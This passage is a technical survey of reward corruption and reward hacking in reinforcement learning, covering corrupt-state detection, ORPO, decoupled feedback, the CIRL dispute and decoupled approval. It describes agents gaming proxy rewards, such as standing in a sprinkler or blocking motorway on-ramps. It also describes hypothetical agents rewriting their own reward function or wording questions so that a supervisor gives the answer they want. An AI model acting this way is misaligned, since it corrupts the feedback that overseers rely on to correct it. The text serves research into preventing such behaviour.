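3. If the new score is above zero, add the state to the set and return to step 2. If it is zero, stop.

Under the assumptions, this finds exactly the corrupt states. One example is Corners, a test grid from the paper with five rows of five tiles. The goal, in the top left corner, is worth 10. Every other tile is worth 10 minus its distance from the goal in rows or columns, whichever is larger, so the goal's neighbours are worth 9 and the tiles in the last row and last column are worth 6. That includes the top right and bottom left corners, but the agent sees a reward of 11 there. The agent starts in the bottom right corner.

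Distance is the number of steps between tiles. The top right corner's reward differs by 4 from that of the tile on its left, which is only one step away. This corner and the bottom left corner each break the condition with eight tiles. No two uncorrupted tiles break it with each other, so an uncorrupted tile has at most two violations, one with each corrupt corner. The algorithm marks the two corners, finds no remaining violations, and stops.

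It then replaces each false reading with the lowest value consistent with the state's uncorrupted neighbours. The tile to the left of the top right corner has a reward of 7 and is one step away, so the corner's reward must be at least 6, which is its true value here. An agent that uses these lower limits never overestimates the reward of a corrupt state. Mancuso and colleagues prove that if some policy that is optimal for the true rewards avoids all corrupt states, then any policy that is optimal for the corrected rewards is also optimal for the true ones.

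They tested the method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent cannot sort states it has not yet visited, so they applied the detection to each sequence of states as the agent experienced it. This requires corrupt states to stand out within every sequence. In Corners, plain PPO went straight to a corrupt corner, with an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. With detection, it reached a true return of 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes, 1.81 times as many as that agent.

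A second grid adds two corrupt tiles on the way to the goal, so the best policy has to pass through corrupt tiles and the optimality proof no longer applies. According to the rewards printed in the paper, the grid also breaks the smoothness condition, because the added tiles have a true reward of 6 and their neighbours have rewards of 8 and 9. The returns were again 48 without detection and 64 with it, but detection took 2.08 times as many episodes. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these episode counts are noisy. They take the result as a sign that weaker assumptions might be enough, which is plausible, but two grids of 25 tiles are limited evidence.

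Supplying the distance can require the designers to know the true rewards quite well already. In the 2017 gridworld, goal tiles worth 0.9 are surrounded by empty tiles worth 0.1, and the corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1. Suppose the designers set a fixed limit on how much the reward may change per step. If the limit is below 0.8, the algorithm marks the goal tiles as corrupt and removes most of their reward. If it is 0.9 or more, the algorithm misses the corrupt tile. The designers would therefore have to choose a limit of at least 0.8 but less than 0.9.

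Corruption may also be smooth. If steam from the shower raises the sensor's reading a little more with every step towards the bathroom, neighbouring readings never differ by much and the algorithm finds no violation. This result therefore does not show that the sensors work. A violation proves that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in a reading or in the designers' idea of distance. Mancuso and colleagues describe their assumptions as a particularly strong prior, and the robot cannot check this prior, just as it cannot check the priors of the CR agent.

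### Staying close to a policy that people trust

Designers often have a working policy before they train a new one, such as a simple controller, a record of how people do the job or an earlier version of the system. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use such a trusted policy to define when an imperfect reward is reasonable. Their "proxy" reward, which corresponds to the observed reward, must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy, which later work calls the reference policy.

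In the flat, the kitchen is worth 0.6, and the shower reads 1 but is worth 0. Suppose the reference policy spends 60 percent of its time in the kitchen, 39 percent in the hall and 1 percent in the shower. The correlation between observed and true reward is then 0.94, even though the shower reading is as wrong as it can be, because the policy is hardly ever there.

An agent that learns to stand in the shower leaves the conditions under which the rewards agreed. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀ by the χ² divergence between their occupancies, where μ(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s:

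χ² = Σ μ_π(s) [ μ_π(s)/μ₀(s) − 1 ]

(Their formula uses pairs of states and actions, but states are enough when the reward doesn't depend on the action.) Let ΔĴ be the gain in average observed reward over the reference policy and ΔJ̇ the gain in true reward. Let σ̂ and σ̇ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

ΔJ̇/σ̇ ≥ (1/r) [ ΔĴ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

provided that π never goes where the reference policy never goes. The bound works because the correlation limits how much the two rewards can disagree under the reference policy. A new policy can turn a small disagreement into a large loss only by spending far more time in the states where it occurs, and χ² measures this. For the flat, leaving out the first step, the results are:

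| Policy | Change in observed reward | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | +0.23 | 0.67 | at least +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Stay in the shower | +0.63 | 99 | at least −0.37 | −0.36 |

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method, ORPO, which maximises the observed reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). In the flat, the kitchen scores 0.52 and the shower 0.02, so the robot stays in the kitchen. In larger tasks ORPO cannot calculate χ² directly, so it trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. It then uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancies.

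Developers of language models already use a related penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs. In their insulin example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks much like the reference policy when only their actions are compared, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also rises much more slowly than χ² divergence for very unusual behaviour.

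They compared the penalties on five tasks. In traffic control, a policy trained on average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on the motorway could move freely. In a small grid, a robot that should water tomatoes gets extra observed reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. This is the shower example in another form. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

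| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

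For the chatbot, occupancy and action penalties are equivalent, and the "true" reward comes from a larger reward model. Without a penalty, every policy ended up with much less true reward than the reference policy, while with the χ² penalty every policy ended up with more. But each penalised result uses the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer who cannot see that reward cannot choose the strength this way.

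Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the guarantee tighter. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the observed one and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In units of σ̇, the true reward gained is then at least

r P − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

where P is the observed gain ΔĴ/σ̂. For the robot that stays in the kitchen, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.16 to 0.19. They also found that ORPO's discriminator had received too little training, so that some policies still went to places the reference policy never visited.

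Their policies did better than ORPO's in the worst case, but not always on the true reward. ORPO earned more true reward on the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks, and less on the pandemic and insulin tasks. In this comparison, ORPO's pandemic policy scored below the reference policy, at −12.84 against −12.01.

Both methods need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it when it is unknown. The choice strongly affected their results on the tomato task, where the reference policy earned 5.96. Their method earned between 6.65 and 8.24 when they set r between 0.2 and 0.6, but at most 1.02 when they set it to 0.1 or to anything from 0.7 to 0.9. ORPO earned less than 1 at every r they tried when they calculated its penalty strength with the formula above. It does well on this task with other strengths, but the designer has to find them by trial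 and error.

The agent can't calculate r from the observed rewards alone, because r is their correlation with the true rewards. Suppose the designers of the flat wanted the robot in the hall, so that the hall was worth 0.6 and the kitchen 0. The observed rewards would be the same, but r would be negative and the guarantee would not apply. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of states for which somebody has supplied the true reward.

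Even a correct r can mislead the designer if the reference policy has never been in the shower. The two rewards then agree everywhere it has been, so r is 1 and λ is 0. With these values, ORPO would apply no penalty, and the robot would go and stand in the shower. The theorem rules this out only by requiring that the new policy never go anywhere the reference policy doesn't. The designer therefore has to enforce that condition separately, and the robot can then never discover a good room that the reference policy missed.

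*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tries instead to avoid choosing r by measuring uncertainty. It gives a reward less weight when several value estimates disagree about an action or when human annotators do. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in tests with simulated annotators. It assumes that rewards that are more wrong produce more disagreement. In the shower, every reading is 1, so value estimates trained on enough of those readings will agree and leave the false reward at full weight. Only the annotators could object, and a robot with self-observed reward does not have that source of information.

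Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human comparisons of behaviour to correct the reward itself. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, then asks a person to compare examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy. It uses the answers to learn a correction that is added to the reward. The correction is designed to leave the reward unchanged for pairs it already ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. The reference policy can be poor, as long as it differs enough to provide a contrast.

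On several of the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used, this approach matched or beat methods that learn a whole reward function from comparisons, and it needed far fewer comparisons. These came from a simulated person whose choices followed the true reward with some random error. In related work, *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu et al., 2025) gives conditions under which plentiful proxy feedback provably reduces the amount of scarce expert data a learner needs.

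In the flat, the person would watch recordings of the robot standing in the shower and wiping the kitchen, and would prefer the second. The robot would learn more about the shower from that one answer than from many readings taken there, because the person can judge the shower without relying on the sensor, which gets wet there.

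## Decoupled feedback: learning a state's reward from other states

Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and asks a person whether it should stand in the shower. The person says no. This answer can correct the false reading of 1, because the robot hears it in a room where nothing has short-circuited. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when it can tell the agent about a state other than the one it is in. They prove that an agent with enough decoupled feedback can learn every true reward, provided it knows an upper limit on the number of corrupt states. The proof assumes that whether a report is wrong depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes.

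### A report for every pair of states

A standard CRMDP has one observed reward for each state. The decoupled version has one for each pair of states. When the agent is in state s, it sees

(s′, R̂_s(s′))

Here s′ is a state drawn at random, possibly s itself, and R̂_s(s′) is the reward of s′ as reported in s. If the agent cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, it sees a blank, #. The states, actions, transitions and true rewards are the same as before. There is no separate corruption function, because any difference between R̂_s(s′) and the true reward Ṙ(s′) counts as corruption.

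In the flat, the true rewards are 0 in the hall, 0.6 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. If the short circuit turns every report that the robot receives in the shower into a 1, the reports are:

| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets only the three entries on the diagonal (0, 0.6 and 1), and the other six are blank. The standard CRMDP is therefore the special case in which R̂_s(s′) = # whenever s′ is not s.

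The observation graph for the full table keeps the three loops of the ordinary case and adds an arrow from each room to each of the other two, so three arrows lead into the shower's reward instead of one. Many real cases would fall between these two. For example, the robot might hear about the shower's reward while in the kitchen, where there are people to ask, but not while in the hall.

### Two states and at most one fault

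Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Self-observed | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same pair of rewards, 0 and 1, in both states. If the true rewards were different, both reports would be false and both states would be corrupt. The agent knows that they can't both be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

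With self-observed reward, the agent has one report about each state. It can rule out (1, 0), which would make both reports false, but not (0, 0) or (1, 1), which would each make only one false.

In this small example, the agent loses no reward by not knowing which of the three is correct, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all of them. In the flat, the agent could lose reward through the same uncertainty, because the room that looks best may be worth nothing.

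### Learning the true reward by majority vote

For the general result, Everitt and colleagues again assume that at most q states outside the safe ones are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. However, a state now counts as uncorrupted if every report the agent receives there is either correct or blank.

Call the states in which the agent can observe the reward of s′ the observers of s′. Theorem 19 in the 2017 paper says that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps if each state has either

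- at least one safe observer, or
- more than 2q observers.

If a state has a safe observer, the agent can believe that observer's report. Otherwise it has more than 2q reports, of which at most q are false, so more than q are correct. The correct reports all give the same number, and no false number can appear more than q times, so the most common number is the true reward.

For example, suppose at most two rooms in a building are corrupt and the robot can observe the shower's reward from five rooms. In the worst case, both corrupt rooms are among the five and give the same false reward, so the robot collects 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. At most two of these can be false, so the true reward is 0. With only four rooms, the robot might collect 0, 0, 1 and 1, and it could not tell which pair was false.

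Any reward value that the agent gets for a state from more than q states must be correct, since at least one of those states is uncorrupted. The agent in the two-state example had only two observers per state, which is equal to 2q, but it succeeded because their reports happened to agree. If it had received (0, 1) in one state and (1, 1) in the other, it would have learned that state 2's reward was 1 but not what state 1's reward was. With more than 2q observers per state, the agent always succeeds, whatever the corrupt reports are.

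Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified corrupt states while learning and then ignored them. Suppose at most one room in the flat is corrupt, and the robot can observe the shower's reward only from the kitchen, where it sees 0, and from the shower itself, where it sees 1. These two observations are tied. But the robot can observe the hall's reward from all three rooms, and it sees 0 from the kitchen and the hall and 1 from the shower. Since at most one room is corrupt, it must be the shower. The robot can now trust every reward it observes from the kitchen, including the shower's reward of 0.

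When the agent sees only the reward of its own state, each state's reward can be observed only from that state. Without safe states, the condition becomes 1 > 2q, which holds only if q is 0 and there is no corruption. Safe states help little, because each one confirms only its own reward, and the reward of every risky state is still observed only from that state, which may be corrupt.

Without safe states, the theorem also requires that fewer than half of all states can be corrupt, because a state cannot have more observers than there are states.

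### What the learning costs

The policy in the proof moves at random until it has collected a report for every pair of states. Everitt and colleagues bound how long this takes using the environment's diameter D, the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the quickest route. An agent taking the quickest route to a given state arrives within 2D steps with probability at least 1/2, because a waiting time exceeds twice its average at most half the time. An agent that picks among |A| actions at random matches the quickest route's actions for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D). Each stretch of 2D steps therefore reaches the state with probability at least 1/(2|A|^(2D)), and the expected wait for a visit is at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps.

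On each visit, the report is about the state the agent wants to hear about with probability 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. This makes the wait |S| times as long. There are |S|² pairs to collect, so the total is at most

4D |A|^(2D) |S|³

The flat needs a third button for this calculation, because the robot has so far had no way back to the hall. With three rooms, three buttons and a diameter of 1, the limit is 972 steps, but a robot that pressed buttons at random would need only about 25 on average. In the 25-tile grid from the earlier experiments, which has five actions and a diameter of 8, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, but a random walk would usually need only several thousand. The limit is therefore enough to prove that learning ends, but too high to predict how long it takes.

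A more practical problem is that the agent has to enter every state repeatedly, including the corrupt ones. The theorem assumes that the agent can always leave a state, which would be untrue of a robot that might fall down the stairs. A safe state can remove most of this problem. If the robot can receive reports about every room while it is in the laboratory, it can stay there until it has heard about them all, without ever going into the shower. With 1,000 rooms and one randomly chosen report per step, this takes about 7,500 steps on average.

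Theorem 20 extends the result from learning to regret. Under the same conditions, the average regret per step of the CR agent, which fails when it has only self-observed reward, goes to zero. Everitt and colleagues first construct a simpler policy that explores at random until it knows the true rewards. What remains is an ordinary MDP with unknown transitions, and the policy hands this over to UCRL2, an existing algorithm with a proven limit on its regret. After t steps, the total regret of the combined policy is at most

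N + c D |S| √(t |A| log t) + √t

where N is the limit on exploration from above and c is about 42. The last term covers the small chance that UCRL2 fails. Every term grows more slowly than t, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Under its own prior, the CR agent's expected regret cannot be higher than the combined policy's. The prior gives every environment a probability above zero, so if the agent's regret grew in proportion to time in even one environment, its expected regret would eventually exceed the combined policy's. Its regret therefore cannot grow in proportion to time in any environment.

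In the six-room flat with two broken sensors, the CR agent could lose 5/6 per step forever. If the robot can observe every room from any room, each room has six observers, which is more than 2q = 4, and the loss per step tends to zero, though it may do so slowly. For the three-room flat, the formula still allows an average regret of about 0.8 per step after a million steps and 0.09 after a hundred million, although a sensible agent would presumably do far better.

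### Stories, evaluations and watching a supervisor

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to three existing proposals for teaching an agent what people value. They compare the proposals by considering what each kind of feedback could tell an agent and where the agent could receive it, but they did not test any of them experimentally.

The first proposal, from Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, is to learn values from stories. News reports, fairy tales, novels and films describe events, actions and their outcomes, which provides evidence about what people consider good. A story can be about almost any state, and an agent can hear it almost anywhere. Each state can therefore be observed from many states, realistically more than 2q. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness. That would be one corrupt state, and the agent would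 hear different stories everywhere else.

In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a particular situation. If it receives these evaluations in a laboratory, the laboratory is a safe observer of every state the evaluator discusses, and one safe observer of a state is enough for the agent to learn that state's true reward.

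Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) does less well because the agent learns about nearby states but very little about distant ones. The agent watches what a supervisor does in the current state. If the supervisor takes one action rather than another, the agent can infer that the states following the first action are at least as good as those following the second.

Imagine a hundred rooms in a row, where the supervisor's behaviour in each room is informative about that room and any room up to two doors away. A room in the middle has five observers, which is enough if at most two rooms are corrupt. The room at the end has only three, which is too few. (This treats the supervisor's actions as if they revealed rewards directly, when they reveal only which states are better. Everitt and colleagues also derived their observation graphs for CIRL informally, and they list an exact condition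 as an open question.)

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" concludes that learning from stories or evaluations can solve sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot, and that CIRL is a borderline case. Unfortunately, it also concludes that the methods that handle corruption better are generally harder to build, with ordinary reinforcement learning agents much the easiest and CIRL agents next.

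They therefore recommend combining sources of feedback, as people do. A child learns from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from its parents' judgements. Each source adds arrows to the observation graph, so a state whose reward can be observed from too few other states with one kind of feedback may be observed from enough of them with several.

The sources also differ in which moments they describe. According to Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a supervisor's action gives information about what could happen next, while a story can describe the past, the present or the future. When people compare two examples of an agent's past behaviour, the agent learns only about events that have already happened. This can still be useful, because the agent can refuse to assign a high reward to a situation that looks good until it has received confirmation in a situation it trusts.

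### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers have disagreed about whether a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) agent can suffer from reward corruption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the setting as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it. For example, the human may do a task less efficiently to show the robot more about the reward.

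Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of this framework, argued in *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), a set of conference slides, that it removes the motive for wireheading. According to him, the standard theory is wrong to treat reward signals as actual rewards. A reward signal, in his view, is something a human does that provides information about the true reward, so a robot that hijacked the signal would lose this information and gain nothing.

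The opposing argument is that a CIRL agent never sees the reward function itself, only evidence that depends on it, such as the action the human considers best, and that this evidence can be corrupted just as a reward can. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* goes further and analyses an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal. Such an agent can never separate a message from what it refers to. If people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with the state of the world, it may conclude that they were satisfied because they sent the reward, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has a motive to interfere. Russell's argument assumes that the robot already understands what a reward signal means.

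Everitt and colleagues contribute an example with two states, for which their conference paper gives the full probabilities. Here is a version set in the flat. The robot can go to the kitchen, go to the shower, or wait. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the supervisor does. If it waits in the shower, the supervisor can either push it towards the kitchen or hold it in place. The robot always sees the supervisor holding it, yet half the time it ends up in the kitchen. Two explanations fit:

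| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the supervisor wants the robot | Kitchen | Shower |
| What the supervisor does in the shower | Pushes | Holds |
| What the robot sees there | Holding (wrong) | Holding (right) |
| Chance of moving to the kitchen after a push | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of moving to the kitchen despite being held | 0% | 50% |

Under both explanations, the robot sees itself being held and moves to the kitchen half the time, so it can't learn which is true by waiting in the shower. If it thinks its vision is more likely to be accurate than faulty, it will conclude that the supervisor wants it in the shower, and it will stay there permanently. If the first explanation is true, its regret is as high as possible.

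The robot can see in the kitchen, but it learns nothing there because the supervisor's actions in the kitchen make no difference. All its evidence about both rooms comes from the shower. The observation graph has no arrows that start in the kitchen, and the condition of Theorem 19 fails.

The example departs from CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, where the human and the robot both observe the state and each other's actions correctly. But a real robot would have to watch its supervisor through a camera, which may fail in some places.

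The example also depends on how the supervisor behaves. A supervisor who realised what the robot was seeing could deliberately hold it in the shower for a while. Under the first explanation, holding always works, so the robot would stop drifting into the kitchen, and the second explanation would no longer fit. The strategy works only if the robot has ruled out a third possibility, that the supervisor wants it in the shower and is good at holding it there.

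Much of the disagreement comes from treating deliberate corruption of the evidence and belief in false evidence as one problem. Russell gives a good reason why a robot would not want to corrupt the evidence knowingly. But the robot in the example goes to the shower because it believes a false observation, not because it wants to corrupt anything, so a better motive would not help. Everitt and colleagues add that their example is considerably more elaborate than anything needed to mislead an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, so CIRL agents may still be less vulnerable.

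### Errors about a state that are the same everywhere

In the table of reports for the flat, the short circuit falsifies the whole row of reports that the robot hears in the shower, and no others. The vote on a room's reward compares the entries in that room's column, only one of which is false.

Suppose instead that every sensor works and the reports come from a supervisor who is wrong about the shower. The tiles have permanent stains, which the supervisor takes for dirt, so the supervisor tells the robot that scrubbing them is worth 1 when it is really worth 0:

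| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Shower | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Because the supervisor is mistaken about the shower, the agent receives the same wrong reward for it from every room, and taking the majority value doesn't correct the error. Adding rooms would only add more observations of the same wrong reward. A laboratory doesn't help either, because even perfect equipment would transmit the supervisor's mistaken opinion.

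This is consistent with the theorem. A state is corrupt if the agent receives any false report there, so all three rooms are corrupt. That makes q equal to 3, and the vote would need more than six observers. The designers may instead count broken sensors, find at most one, set q to 1, and wrongly trust the result.

Everitt and colleagues defend their assumption only for sensory corruption, which they say depends on the agent's current state and not on the state it is observing. They suggest analysing irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations under other assumptions, and they note that quantilisation still applies because it does not depend on where the corruption comes from.

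But people's mistakes matter, since all three proposals rely on people for feedback. Mancuso and colleagues point out that an agent that learns a reward function from an expert can learn a corrupt one if the expert's rationality is limited or the demonstrations are poor. Stories have a similar weakness. If novels make reckless courage look better than it is, an agent will get that impression whatever state it reads them in.

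Sensors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a camera fixed to the bathroom ceiling sends the robot pictures of the shower, whichever room the robot is in. If steam fogs the lens, the report on the shower will be wrong in every room. Everitt and colleagues' premise is plausible for equipment the robot carries, such as its own reward sensor or receiver, but much less plausible for equipment installed at the place it measures.

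The proof requires less than the premise. The vote on a state is correct if at most q of that state's observers give a false report about it. Errors can depend on both the position and the state, as long as no column has more than q of them. For example, a camera in the kitchen might show the hall clearly and the shower badly. This adds one false entry to the shower's column and none to the others, although the formal definition would count the whole kitchen as corrupt.

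The designers should therefore ask whether the reports about a given state could all be wrong for the same reason. If the robot phones one supervisor from five different rooms to ask about the same state, the five answers help guard against faults in its receiver, but not against the supervisor's errors of judgement. To guard against those, the robot could ask five supervisors. By the same arithmetic, five are enough if at most two are wrong about any one state. But if all five judge dirt by the same misleading photograph, they are likely to make the same mistake.

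### Hidden states, infinite worlds and corruption the agent causes

Theorem 19 keeps the standard CRMDP's assumptions that the states are known and finite in number and that the corruption is fixed. With decoupled feedback, the agent must know both which state it is in and which state each report describes. A robot that took the kitchen for two different rooms might count one observer twice.

The policy in the proof must collect a report for every pair of states, which is impossible if there are infinitely many states. It is also impossible to count 2q observers for a state the learner doesn't know about. Everitt and colleagues ask what condition on the observation graph could replace this count.

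The model can represent some corruption that the agent causes if the state includes it, as with the cut sensor wire. But if the robot gets only false reports while its receiver wire is cut, three of the flat's six states are corrupt. The vote then needs more than six observers but can have at most six, so the robot has no guarantee unless its designers can tell it that the states with an intact wire are safe.

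Other kinds of interference affect the people or programs that supply the feedback. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls this feedback tampering. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that receives wireless updates to its reward function from the manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum. Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor which to make, but phrases the question so that the supervisor is very likely to say paper clips. The supervisor's answer would be misleading whichever room the robot was in, even though it would reach the robot intact.

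Everitt and Hutter still think that decoupled feedback gives some protection here. If the learner already has data from many sources showing that tampering is bad, any tampering will at first lower the agent's reward, so the agent may never start. With a plain reward signal, the reward can rise as soon as the agent begins to tamper. But an agent that plans far enough ahead might accept the initial loss and keep supplying false data until the learner's estimate changed. A slower learner would be harder to corrupt this way, but it would also take longer to respond to people's corrections. Everitt and Hutter conclude that decoupled feedback is valuable but may not be enough by itself.

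In the model, the agent cannot steer the feedback in this way, because the state each report describes is chosen at random. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions, in which the agent receives feedback on an action drawn separately from the one it takes.

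## Decoupled feedback in trained neural networks

The learner in Theorem 19 must collect a report for every pair of states, which is infeasible when the input is camera images. In 2020, six DeepMind researchers, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, adapted decoupled feedback to neural networks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, describes an agent that takes one action, asks a supervisor about another, and learns only from the answer. The method targets tampering, in which the agent's action changes the feedback it receives.

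### Queries and answers

The method uses a model called the corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in the same year. It keeps an ordinary MDP's reward function for evaluation and adds a separate source of feedback. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends the user a query k. The user's answer is

d = δ(s, k)

Meanwhile the action moves the agent to a new state s′, and what the agent observes is

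d̂ = c(s′, k, d)

where c is the corruption function. Because c depends on s′, the agent can influence the corruption by choosing where to go. A robot that knocks over its receiver, for example, arrives in a state where it hears every answer wrongly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where the agent always asks about the action it is taking and the answer is the reward. The decoupled CRMDP corresponds to asking about a randomly chosen state.

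Uesato and colleagues use a kind of feedback called approval. Each query names an action, and the supervisor answers with a number that is higher the more they want the agent to take that action in its current state. Unlike a reward, approval takes later consequences into account. Unlocking the cleaning cupboard earns a robot no reward, but a supervisor who wants a clean kitchen would approve of it. The agent therefore does not have to plan. It can use a discount factor γ of 0 and take whichever action has the highest expected approval, which is called myopic optimisation.

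The No Free Lunch theorem applies here too, so the method needs an assumption about the corruption. Uesato and colleagues assume that in each state the corruption adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the question was:

d̂ = d + b(s′)

This description fits a button that adds 10 to the next score, but not one that adds 10 only to scores for pressing the button.

### Taking one action and asking about another

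In each state, the network gives every action a probability. The agent independently samples two actions from these probabilities, one to take and one to ask about. The two may be the same. After acting, it receives feedback on the second action and adjusts the network to make that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the feedback. Standard approval training is identical except that the agent always asks about the action it takes.

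Suppose a robot can wipe the kitchen or press a button on its receiver that adds 10 to the next approval score it receives. The supervisor scores wiping 1 and pressing 0. With standard approval training, the robot observes 1 when it wipes and 0 + 10 = 10 when it presses, so it learns to press.

With decoupled approval, there are four combinations. If the robot currently chooses each action half the time, they are equally likely:

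| Action taken | Action asked about | Observed answer | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe | Wipe | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wipe | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Wipe | 11 | +5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | −5.0 |

Answers about wiping average (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and answers about pressing average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Both averages are 5 too high because the robot presses the button half the time, but the difference between them is still the true difference of 1. This difference stays the same however often the robot presses the button. If it pressed the button on 90 percent of steps, the averages would be 10 and 9.

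The last column gives the change in the log-odds of wiping, before it is multiplied by the step size. The average is +0.25, exactly what it would be if the button did nothing. Under standard approval training, only the first and last rows occur, and the average is −2.25.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a slower procedure in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. The action cannot corrupt its own score because the score comes first. Decoupled approval provides much the same protection without making the agent wait, so the supervisor can answer later.

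### Why the corruption cancels

The proof for policy gradients, the family of methods that adjust action probabilities directly, takes a few lines. Write π(k|s) for the probability of drawing k in state s, and ∇ log π(k|s) for the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇ log π(k|s)]

The new state s′ depends on the action taken, and the agent drew that action independently of k. The average of the product b(s′) ∇ log π(k|s) is therefore the product of the averages, and the expression splits into

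E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The last factor is always zero. It is the sum over all k of π(k|s) ∇ log π(k|s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k|s). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0. This leaves only the first term, which is the update the agent would make without corruption. If the agent asked about the action it took, s′ would depend on k, and the split would not be possible.

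This argument does not assume a limit on how many states are corrupt or how large the corruption is. The majority vote needed such a limit, and the designers had to know it. The supervisor also does not have to recognise tampering. In the example, pressing the button gets a 0 only because it does not clean anything. Uesato and colleagues consider this important because supervisors are unlikely to anticipate every form of tampering.

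The corruption still makes updates noisy, because it cancels only on average. In the example, single updates range from −5 to +5.5 around a mean of 0.25. The robot would need about 220 steps for the typical error in its average update to fall to the size of the mean update, compared with one step if there were no button. The noise shrinks as the robot learns to press the button less often.

The broken shower sensor does not meet the assumption, because it replaces every answer with 1 instead of adding to it, but decoupling still helps. Suppose the robot stands in the hall, where the supervisor rates going to the kitchen at 0.6 and going to the shower at 0, and any answer that reaches the robot in the shower turns into a 1. A robot that goes to each room half the time observes an average of 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the shower. The gap is half its true size, but the kitchen still scores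 higher. The kitchen would lead by 0.006 even if the robot went to the shower on 99 percent of steps, and the robot would learn nothing only if it always went there.

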